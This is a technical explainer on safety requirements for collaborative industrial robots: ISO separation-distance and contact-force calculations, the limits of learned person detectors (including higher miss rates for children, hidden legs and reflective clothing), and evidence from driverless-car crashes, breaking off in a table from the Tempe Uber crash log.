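ISO published the first part of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2006, covering only the robot itself. In 2011 it revised that part and added a second for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 texts with their successors clause by clause. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to share a space: keeping the robot at a monitored standstill while a person was present, guiding it by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The standard generally required performance level d, but it gave hardly any detail on how to implement the four methods.

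ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, supplied the missing detail, with formulas for the distance a robot must keep from a person and contact limits for 29 regions of the body. Because it had less authority than a full standard, integrators had to combine its recommendations with requirements from another document.

In February 2025, new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 took in most of the specification. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The separation formulas are now in the second part's Annex L, which is binding. The contact limits are in its Annex M, which is officially only informative, but Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential because the main text refers to it and the standard now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. The first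 part, which covers the robot itself, now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to remain valid until about spring 2027, which would give manufacturers roughly two years to adapt.

The new text also drops the term "collaborative robot", which the 2011 edition had defined as a type of machine. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to the second part that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding equipment. ISO compares two handling jobs, one with a small hot metal bolt and the other with a large box of paper tissues. The same arm could do both, but the bolt is more dangerous even though it is smaller.

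Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, see the change in wording as a response to the common mistake of believing that a cobot is safe by design and therefore taking too few precautions with the installation around it. Under the new wording, a large conventional robot can also be part of a collaborative application, even though it is not designed to be harmless, if an integrator adds sensors that stop it in time.

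### How far away must the robot stay?

In speed and separation monitoring, "in time" is defined by the protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between a hazardous moving part of the robot and a person. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* takes this definition from ISO/TS 15066. If the person gets any closer, the robot may be unable to stop before they reach it.

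To see what the distance must contain, consider a person walking straight towards a robot that is moving straight towards them. Nothing slows the robot at first, because the sensor has to complete a measurement and the controller has to process it. This is the reaction time, T_r. The brakes then need a stopping time, T_s, to bring the arm to a halt. The person keeps walking throughout both periods, so at speed v_h they cover

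$$S_h = v_h\,(T_r + T_s)$$

During the reaction time, the robot travels at its full speed v_r:

$$S_r = v_r\,T_r$$

While braking, the robot covers a further stopping distance S_s. If it slows down evenly, its average speed is half its initial speed, so S_s = v_r T_s / 2. Real arms slow down less evenly, and a heavy load or an outstretched position can lengthen the stop. For robots without a safety function that limits the stopping time or distance, the 2025 standard therefore requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension.

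Three allowances remain. C is the intrusion distance, which covers the part of the body that can get past the detection boundary before the sensor responds. Z_d covers the error in the measured position of the person, and Z_r the error in the position of the robot. The full sum, in the notation of ISO/TS 15066 that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) also uses, is

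$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the standard walking speed in these calculations, and a robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the stopping time is 0.3 seconds. The sensor reliably detects objects of 70 mm or more, so it might miss an arm. DGUV sets the intrusion distance for such a sensor at 850 mm, the length of an outstretched arm. The position error is 50 mm for the person, as in DGUV's own calculations, and 20 mm for the robot.

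| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance, S_s | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance, C | outstretched arm | 0.85 m |
| Person's position error, Z_d | | 0.05 m |
| Robot's position error, Z_r | | 0.02 m |
| Total, S_p | | 1.81 m |

The robot's movement accounts for only 0.25 metres of this distance, while nearly half is the length of an arm that the sensor might miss. For a 3D sensor, DGUV also adds the size of the smallest detectable object, because a body part may have to be entirely inside the zone before the sensor detects it. That would bring the total to 1.88 metres.

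The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Change | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81 m |
| Reaction time of 0.4 s instead of 0.1 s | 2.59 m |
| Person's position known to within 20 cm instead of 5 cm | 1.96 m |
| Both of these | 2.74 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force | 1.41 m |
| Sensor that detects objects of 55 mm, with an intrusion distance of 0.388 m | 1.35 m |

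Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres, or (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving. A position error adds only its own length. If a learned detector supplied the person's position, its delay and position error would be included in the sum, but the sum would not account for a person it missed.

A few tens of centimetres of separation distance can matter a great deal on a factory floor, because the protected area grows with the square of its radius. For an arm that reaches 1.3 metres in every direction, increasing the separation distance from 1.81 to 2.74 metres increases the protected area from about 30 square metres to about 51.

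The last row of the table shows the benefit of finer detection. At 55 mm a sensor can typically detect an upper arm, so the designer has to allow only for a forearm and hand. For a stationary hazard and a total response time of 0.3 seconds, DGUV calculates a safety distance of 1,580 mm for a sensor that detects 200 mm objects, 1,450 mm for one that detects 70 mm objects, and 973 mm for one that detects 55 mm objects. Improving detection from 200 to 70 mm therefore saves only 130 mm of distance, compared with 477 mm for the improvement from 70 to 55 mm.

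#### Adjusting the speed as people move

A slower robot needs less room, so the controller can calculate the highest safe speed for the current distance instead of stopping the robot as soon as someone comes within a fixed distance. Parma and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, constant braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a combined allowance of 0.25 metres. With those figures, the robot may move at 1.41 metres per second when the person is two metres away and at 0.56 metres per second when they are one metre away. It must have stopped by the time they are 0.49 metres away.

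The calculation assumes the person is always walking towards the robot, even when they are slowing down to pick up a part. In a simulation that replayed recorded human movements for just over four hours, a robot using this method averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A robot whose controller used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach completed 994 laps. The comparison exaggerates how much the standard method slows the work, because the second robot could also swerve around the person, which is not acceptable in many factories. The result still shows why integrators are tempted to choose more convenient assumptions.

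*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, for example, used a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres per second in its experiment, half the usual figure, because the workspace was small. The same choice would cut 32 centimetres from the distance in the worked example above. Someone standing at a bench may have no room to build up walking speed, but their hands can still move faster than a person walks. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, uses 2 metres per second for arm movements.

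#### Two sets of symbols

ISO 13855 has its own version of the formula, and ISO changed it in 2024. The current form, as given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the German maker of safety equipment, is

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + S_M + Z$$

where S_M is present only if the hazard itself can move towards the person. The terms correspond as follows.

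| Quantity | ISO/TS 15066 | ISO 13855:2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s) | K × T |
| Robot's travel while reacting and braking | S_r + S_s | S_M |
| Reach past the detection boundary | C | D_DS |
| Person's position error | Z_d | Z_P, part of Z |
| Robot's position error | Z_r | Z_M, part of Z |

With the speeds and times of the worked example, S_M is 0.25 metres, the sum of S_r and S_s. The new term can also account for any speed the robot gains before it begins to brake. Designers will meet both sets of symbols for some time, because ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and a dated reference covers only the edition cited.

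In any notation, the result is only as accurate as the times used to calculate it. According to Pilz, engineers measuring the response time of a new machine use the highest of ten measurements. COVR's protocol for testing an installed system with 3D laser sensors calls for a high-speed camera.

### When contact is allowed

Separation monitoring helps little when a person and a robot must work on the same part at the same time, so these jobs rely on power and force limiting. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something and presses on it. In transient contact, the robot hits the person briefly and the person can recoil.

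The limits for pressing come largely from a University of Mainz pain study of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers. According to a DGUV summary, a machine pressed a probe against 29 places on each person's body with steadily increasing force, in three rounds, while a film recorded the pressure. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports that the subjects pressed a button when it began to hurt. The limits are therefore based on pain rather than injury, which leaves a margin of safety because an ordinary bump usually hurts before it does lasting damage.

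The pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. The standard-setters chose single values from that range, so a robot that stays within the limits will probably still hurt some people. DGUV concludes in its *Pain threshold map* that the study produced significant limits, whereas earlier ones were guideline values from the literature and random laboratory tests. Yet *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey.

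The limits for impacts have weaker support than those for slow pressure. In the Mainz study, the probe pressed slowly against participants rather than striking them. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, on the reasoning that tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. Zanella and colleagues find this consistent with the biomechanical evidence, but they also cite newer experiments that measured impacts directly. DGUV (2019) reported on work by the research institute Fraunhofer IFF to refine the limits and contribute to the revision of ISO/TS 15066. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard nevertheless kept the old values.

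#### From a force limit to a speed limit

A controller cannot set the force of a collision directly, but it can set the speed beforehand. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct how the standard gets from one to the other. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring between them that represents soft tissue of stiffness k. When the robot hits at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that instant. The energy that has gone into the spring by then is

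$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal at the maximum permissible force gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

A higher force limit permits a higher speed, while stiffer tissue or a heavier robot requires a lower one. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. It uses 2 kg for the forearm, somewhat more than a forearm weighs, because part of the upper arm moves with it. It uses 75 kg for the thigh, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

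Suppose a robot arm with 20 kg of moving parts carries a 5 kg load, so its effective mass, m_R, is 15 kg, and it hits a person's forearm. If the force limit for a blow is 300 newtons and the stiffness is 40 newtons per millimetre (round figures chosen for illustration), the maximum permissible speed is 1.13 metres per second. If the forearm is lying on a table, the force limit for pressing applies instead. With an illustrative limit of 150 newtons, the maximum permissible speed drops to 0.56 metres per second.

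Zanella and colleagues argue that this reduction is too small. A forearm pinned to a table cannot recoil, so they would treat its mass as infinite in the calculation. In the example, that would reduce the speed to 0.19 metres per second, a third of what the standard's method permits. Their objection deserves weight because accident records show that robots have typically killed people by trapping them. In their experiments, the specification's estimate of the robot's mass was usually too cautious, but in some arm positions it missed dynamic effects that could be dangerous.

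#### Sharp tools and heads

The study also produced pressure limits, so the area of contact matters as much as the force. The permissible force is the permissible pressure multiplied by the area, so halving the area also halves the permissible speed. This is why cobots have rounded surfaces. A gripper with narrow edges or a sheet-metal part can undo that advantage. A blade's contact area is so small that the permissible speed is too low to be useful, so the integrator has to cover the blade or keep people away from it.

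The 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head, a point the 2016 specification emphasised less. Pain on the skin is a poor guide to what a blow might do to an eye or the brain. Designers can often avoid contact with the head by keeping the robot's path below head height, but this does not protect a worker who bends down.

The 2025 standard requires measurements that make power and force limiting more expensive to set up. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or a physical barrier to often remain the better choice for fast work. They think the extra engineering costs could slow the spread of collaborative robots where sharing the space is not strictly necessary.

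### Whom the standards have in mind

ISO describes the people around an industrial robot as "working adults". The second part of ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, including factories, warehouses and laboratories. It does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, or to medical robots, household robots or service robots that the public may encounter.

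The restriction affects the figures as well as the legal scope. The subjects in the Mainz study were all healthy, and the youngest was 18. A small child may be thinner than a 200 mm test piece and can crawl through gaps that would stop an adult. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second suits a worker, but someone running at 3 metres per second would cover an extra 56 centimetres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the worked example needs to stop. The intrusion distance might allow for this if the runner's arms were down, but not if they were stretched out in front.

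Even inside a factory, ISO 10218 covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's own travel, which fall under other rules. When a fixed arm, driverless carts and workers share a floor, the separation distance around the arm comes from ISO 10218, but the carts need their own safety assessment.

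## How does learned human detection work, and whom does it miss?

Whom a learned detector misses depends largely on the examples it was trained on and on the rules people used to label them.

### From labelled images to a stop

Learned human detection begins with annotators drawing rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the people in thousands of images. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) did this for more than 28,000 images of pedestrians in a Montreal car park. They labelled every hundredth video frame, used software to estimate the boxes in the frames between, and then corrected the results frame by frame.

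A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network gives a region of the image a score s between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates a person. A program compares the score with the label y, which is 1 for a person and 0 for anything else. A common measure of the error is

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\right]$$

For a labelled person, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this many times. Liu and colleagues started with networks already trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, then trained them on their own images for up to 50 passes.

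Training reduces the network's average error, so rare cases have little influence. If one in a thousand of the people in the training images is crouching, and the network gives that person a score of 0.1, the average error over all the people rises by only about 0.002. A network can therefore do well on average and still miss crouching workers. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) applies the same reasoning to groups of pedestrians, where one would expect fewer errors on the larger group.

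Some detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then score each one. Others do everything in a single pass, which *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes as faster but less accurate. Both kinds produce boxes with scores, and the software discards any box that scores below the threshold. Some networks also estimate body pose, the positions of joints such as elbows and wrists, which gives the machine a rough location for a hand.

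A tracker then links the boxes from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues' camera recorded up to 15 images a second. At that rate, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would move about 11 centimetres between images. If the detector briefly misses a person, the tracker can estimate their position from their earlier movement. Some trackers also compare appearances to find a person again after something has hidden them. But a tracker can't follow a person the detector has never detected.

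Tracking can also add delay. A system that waits for three more images before accepting a new detection as a person will have fewer false alarms, but at 15 images a second its reaction time will be 0.2 seconds longer. In the earlier worked example, that delay would add 52 centimetres to the separation distance between the robot and the person.

### Where does "person" end?

Annotators need a rule for doubtful cases, and that rule partly replaces the missing definition. Several of these cases could occur in a factory.

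| Doubtful case | If annotators label it as a person | If they label it as background |
|---|---|---|
| A hand reaching round a cabinet | The arm can stop for a hand, but a glove on a bench may also stop it | Training discourages the network from reporting a body part that robots often injure |
| A person under a sheet | Covered equipment may cause needless stops | The detector may miss anyone who is covered up |
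| A mannequin | Stored mannequins cause needless stops | The detector may fail tests that use mannequins in place of people |
| A reflection in a polished door | The arm may stop for someone far away, and the measured position is wrong | No harm if the camera also has a direct view of the person |

None of these answers is right for every site. Road-safety testers want a car to brake for a mannequin, while the owner of a clothing warehouse would want a robot to keep working beside one. Whether to count an isolated hand as a person should depend on the injury the machine could cause. A rule for pedestrians may leave out isolated hands because cars rarely encounter them.

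Liu and colleagues treated a wheelchair and the person in it as a single unit and drew one box around both. When someone was pushing the wheelchair, they labelled the two people as a group and also labelled each person separately. Including the chair makes sense for a robot that has to keep its distance, because the footrests may be the first thing it hits. A dataset whose boxes contain only the human body would give that robot a different boundary.

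Other rules determine which errors count when researchers test a detector. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so their miss rates leave out people who were smaller or more hidden. They counted a pedestrian as detected only if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered.

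Suppose the annotator's box is 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same width around only the top 80 pixels. The overlap is 80/180, or 44%, so the test counts a miss. A robot that stops for any reported person would still have stopped, but one that uses the box to calculate its distance from the person might get the person's position wrong. The stricter rule is therefore more relevant to the second robot.

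Engineers can also detect people by a physical property other than shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that detects people by how their clothing reflects different wavelengths of light. The camera could find someone whose outline is unrecognisable after a disaster, but in a clothing store it would produce numerous false alarms from empty garments.

### Moving the threshold

A few invented scores illustrate the effect of the threshold. Suppose four workers and four objects come near a robot arm during a shift.

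| What comes near | Score | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker walking towards the camera | 0.93 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Worker seen from the side | 0.62 | Miss | Stop | Stop |
| Worker tying a shoe | 0.41 | Miss | Miss | Stop |
| Worker behind a large box | 0.18 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Coat on a moving rack | 0.57 | Keep working | Needless stop | Needless stop |
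| Cart with a tall load | 0.33 | Keep working | Keep working | Needless stop |
| Pallet on a truck | 0.21 | Keep working | Keep working | Keep working |
| Empty cart | 0.06 | Keep working | Keep working | Keep working |
| **Misses / needless stops** | | **3 / 0** | **2 / 1** | **1 / 2** |

A threshold of 0.15 would protect the last worker, but the pallet would then stop the arm too, and only the empty cart could pass. The factory can avoid this tradeoff only with a detector that better separates the scores of workers and objects, for instance by scoring the worker behind the box higher than the pallet.

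Real detectors differ greatly in this respect. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight of them on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The table shows the share of pedestrians that three of these detectors missed as the threshold rose.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN, trained on pedestrians | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
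| F2DNet, trained on pedestrians | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-S, a general object detector | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

A score of 0.5 evidently means different things in different detectors, so an engineer can't copy a threshold from one to another. The first column shows the results at a threshold of zero, where the software keeps every box the detector proposes, however low its score. Even then, YOLOv12-S misses about one pedestrian in seventeen, and lowering the threshold further cannot recover those people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report missed pedestrians but not how many false alarms each setting produced.

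### Why factories want it, and what they can buy

The main attraction of learned human detection is that a robot doesn't have to slow down for carts and pallets. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype with three zones around a robot arm. The arm slows and then stops as a person comes closer, much as it would with a scanner's two fields, but a driverless cart can cross all three zones without changing the arm's speed.

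The main gain from learned detection is that it can tell people from carts. Cameras can also cover more than a laser scanner's flat plane, but 3D safety sensors already do this without learning. Learned detection can also work without ordinary images. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) applies it to laser measurements taken from above, after training on labelled data from the same crane's workspace. It measures performance separately at different distances, which gives a user some idea of the range within which the system works.

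The German sensor makers ifm and SICK each sell an AI product as assistance for drivers and machine operators. In *Innovative AI camera for person and collision protection*, ifm says its O3M AI camera detects pedestrians up to 25 metres away and describes uses on forklifts, construction machines and refuse trucks. The benefits are mostly better warnings. For example, a refuse truck driver would no longer get an alarm for every small branch in the way. Vollmuth reports in *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* that SICK's Visionary AI-Assist also classifies people so that a mobile machine can give selective warnings.

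Neither description gives a performance level or a safety integrity level. ifm says its camera meets all European and global standards, but an integrator would need a specific level and failure rate to use it in a safety function. Vollmuth lists tests of SICK's device for electromagnetic compatibility, vibration and shock. These tests show that the hardware can survive on an excavator, but not how often the software misses a person.

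A missing grade suggests that the makers expect a driver to remain responsible for stopping, though it does not prove that no certificate exists. The number of acceptable misses depends heavily on whether there is such a driver. A warning that works nine times out of ten may help a forklift driver who is also looking out for people, provided the driver does not come to rely on it. An unattended robot arm with the same detection rate would hit one person in ten. PROTECT is meant for unattended arms, but it is still a prototype, and Fraunhofer IKS describes the safety of AI components as an open issue on which it wants the views of industry and certifiers.

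### The Fraunhofer trial

One of the more informative results for factories comes from Kurzidem and colleagues, who had people work beside a robot arm in the middle of a laboratory laid out as a production hall. Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one camera might still be visible from another. The researchers themselves labelled the people and the driverless carts, and they describe their detection algorithms as common and publicly available.

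They built the test set by searching for situations in which such detectors struggle. When they found a new difficulty, or one with too few examples, they recorded more examples. The final set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. The detector missed 1,897 of these people, or 25.2%.

The team deliberately collected hard cases, and the percentage depends on the mix of cases, so it does not estimate how many workers the system would miss on an ordinary day. The team also counted missed people in single frames, so the count may include someone the detector found a moment later or in another camera's image. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would meet their reliability target, but only if the misses were statistically independent. Their own examples of systematic failure make that doubtful.

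The miss rate also depends on whether people the camera cannot see are labelled. The test set includes people who were fully covered, and some situations in the trial hid a person completely from one camera. Suppose 500 of the 7,532 labels belonged to people who were invisible in that image, and the detector missed them all. Leaving them out would reduce the miss rate to 1,397 in 7,032, or 19.9%, with no change to the detector. Including them is reasonable when testing whether the cameras cover the room, but it reveals little about the network.

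Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous situations they found into three groups. They do not say how many misses belong to each, so the trial cannot show which problem is the most common.

| Failure group | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A box hides most of the worker carrying it | Cameras at several angles |
| Unusual pose | A worker bends down to tie a shoe | Motion detection without AI |
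| Unexpected appearance | A worker wears a fire protection suit | More varied training images, or techniques for adapting the network |

The examples share a cause in the training data. Most public datasets show people walking or standing upright, and many contain little protective clothing. Occlusion also reduces the information about the person in the image, though a network can still learn to recognise what remains visible. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a monitor that looks for individual body parts as well as whole people, so that it can report someone who is mostly hidden.

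Motion detection can find a worker in an unfamiliar suit as soon as they move, but not one who is kneeling still. It also reacts to carts, so the system would have to recognise each cart reliably to ignore it.

Kurzidem and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the detector produced, or how often the arm would have stopped for a cart. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the threshold was strict or lenient, or whether the system would have saved the factory any time.

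### Which people do detectors miss?

Most of the larger studies concern pedestrians in street images. Their miss rates can't be applied to a factory, where the cameras, backgrounds and distances differ. But they include enough people to separate effects that a trial in one laboratory would mix together.

#### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used labelled joint positions to sort pedestrians by posture. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed an average of 22.5% of all pedestrians. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together, as when standing still, than for people with bent or open legs. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or from behind (by 6.3 points). People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car.

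People with a bent elbow, who are often carrying or holding something, were 4.9 points less likely to be missed than people with straight arms. This seems to conflict with the Fraunhofer trial, but the two findings are compatible if carrying an object makes a person harder to detect only when the object hides much of the body.

Hidden legs had a much larger effect than posture. Miss rates were 21.1 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 points for part of the head. This is a concern in factories, where benches, carts and pallets tend to hide the lower body.

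Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule. If annotators drew their boxes around the whole body, including the hidden legs, a detector that boxed only the visible half would often fail the 50% overlap test. The general-purpose YOLOv12-S had a gap of about 33 points for a hidden ankle, and further training on pedestrian images reduced it to about 21. That training may have made the network better at finding partly hidden people, or it may have taught it to draw boxes the way pedestrian annotators do. Only the first improvement would help a robot that stops for any reported person.

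Pedestrians' size in the image does not explain the differences between postures. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, every difference stayed in the same direction and the averages changed by less than 1.5 points. But they did not hold the other attributes constant, so people who stood still may also have been more crowded or more hidden.

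#### Children

Researchers have known for years that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found clearly worse performance on children, but Li and colleagues point out that it concentrated on older methods that used hand-designed features. They therefore tested eight deep-learning detectors. Two annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians in four street-image datasets as adults or children, and a third person helped resolve disagreements.

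On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight did significantly worse on children. The relative gap was widest among the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, for instance, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children, five times the rate.

Li and colleagues suggest that size may explain this, since children take up fewer pixels and the pedestrians the detectors missed also tended to be small in the image. That is plausible, but the study does not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, which would separate size from other causes. Another possible cause is that the networks had few children to learn from. Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, and the training images may have had a similar imbalance. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes* (2024) discusses how such imbalances in a dataset can carry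 over to models trained on it.

If detectors miss children because they look small in the image, a sharper or closer camera should help, while a lack of examples calls for more pictures of children in the training data. The misses are dangerous either way, since a car needs as much distance to stop for a child as for an adult. A factory may have no children, but a kneeling worker looks about as tall as a child in the image and could be missed too, especially by a distant camera.

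#### Skin tone and lighting

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* reported that detectors were uniformly worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Li and colleagues used labels for 3,513 people in American street images and found that eight detectors missed, on average, 30.2% of people with light skin and 29.7% of people with dark skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the eight missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

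Results from a newer benchmark for measuring bias in image models point the other way again. According to Springer Nature Research Communities' *FHIBE*, models tended to do better on people who were younger or had lighter skin, but the results varied with the model and the task. The benchmark covers face recognition and other tasks as well as person detection, so this tendency is weak evidence about pedestrian detectors. Together, the studies do not support a single figure for the effect of skin tone, so a buyer would have to test the specific detector.

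Darkness had a larger and more consistent effect, though factories can control their lighting. In Li and colleagues' study, the average miss rate rose from 17.2% by day to 33.2% at night for men and from 17.3% to 36.6% for women, so a gap between men and women appeared only after dark.

#### Wheelchair users

Nobody appears to have measured how often current detectors miss wheelchair users in a way that can be compared with the figures for children. Liu and colleagues note that the best-known driving datasets do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from other pedestrians, so researchers cannot calculate a separate miss rate from those labels. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images that includes wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but only in indoor settings such as hospitals.

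Liu and colleagues' own dataset fills part of this gap, with nine categories of pedestrian. The best of seven detectors reached an average precision of 49.5%. That score depends on drawing an accurate box and choosing the right category as well as finding each person, so it is not a miss rate. A detector scores lower if it confuses someone in a wheelchair with someone pushing one, although a robot would stop for either. The people in the images were graduate students acting with borrowed equipment, and real users may sit and move differently.

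*WheelPose* (2024) reports that models for estimating body pose are less accurate for people with disabilities, and it attributes their absence from training data to the difficulty of taking part in data collection. Moura (2022) describes a researcher who tested a model with images of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, from the American disability rights organisation DREDF, mentions modelling and anecdotes in which automated vehicles sped up instead of stopping for a wheelchair user. These accounts are a reason to test learned detection with wheelchair users, but they do not show how common failures are.

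#### Reflective clothing

Clothing that makes people easier for human drivers to see can make them harder for a machine to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, under varied street lighting. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

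The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips, although it did brake for black or white clothing when there was street lighting. The Mazda slowed for the jacket but never for the strips. Under the brightest lighting, it cut its speed by 84% for a mannequin in plain black.

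Strips on the joints help human drivers because people readily recognise the movement of a walking body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' systems may have registered separate bright segments rather than a complete human form. They tested each car as a whole, so their results cannot show whether the camera, the recognition software or the braking logic was at fault. They tested one car of each model and did no statistical tests. They also caution that strips on black clothing differ from real safety wear, which usually has a fluorescent background.

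AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) addressed that last point. The American motoring association tested four newer cars at the same speed, with its mannequin dressed in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road crews wear. The clothing did not worsen the systems' performance by day, but at night, without street lighting, the results depended on the car.

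| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, 2024 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry, 2025 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu, 2025 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Overall, the clothing seemed to make almost no difference, but the Honda gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs. With so few runs, its drop from two to zero could be chance, but the failure of a different Honda model in the IIHS tests makes that less likely. The technology has improved quickly. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of these four models avoided none of their 16 night-time collisions.

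Kidd and Spivey suspect that the test mannequins may contribute to the problem. Manufacturers can tune a system to a standard mannequin in standard clothes, and that system may then do worse with real people, who vary more. They recommend that testers vary the clothing. A factory has an advantage because it can decide what its workers wear and how bright the hall is, then test the detector under those conditions. It would have to repeat the test whenever it introduced new vests.

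## What has use on public roads shown?

Driverless cars rely on learned detection to avoid people and have no driver on board to correct a miss. Their crashes also leave a public record that factories lack. In the United States, their operators must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also publishes how far its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate an injury rate. After some serious crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigating agency, obtains the car's moment-by-moment log of its software's output.

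### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's log.

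| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
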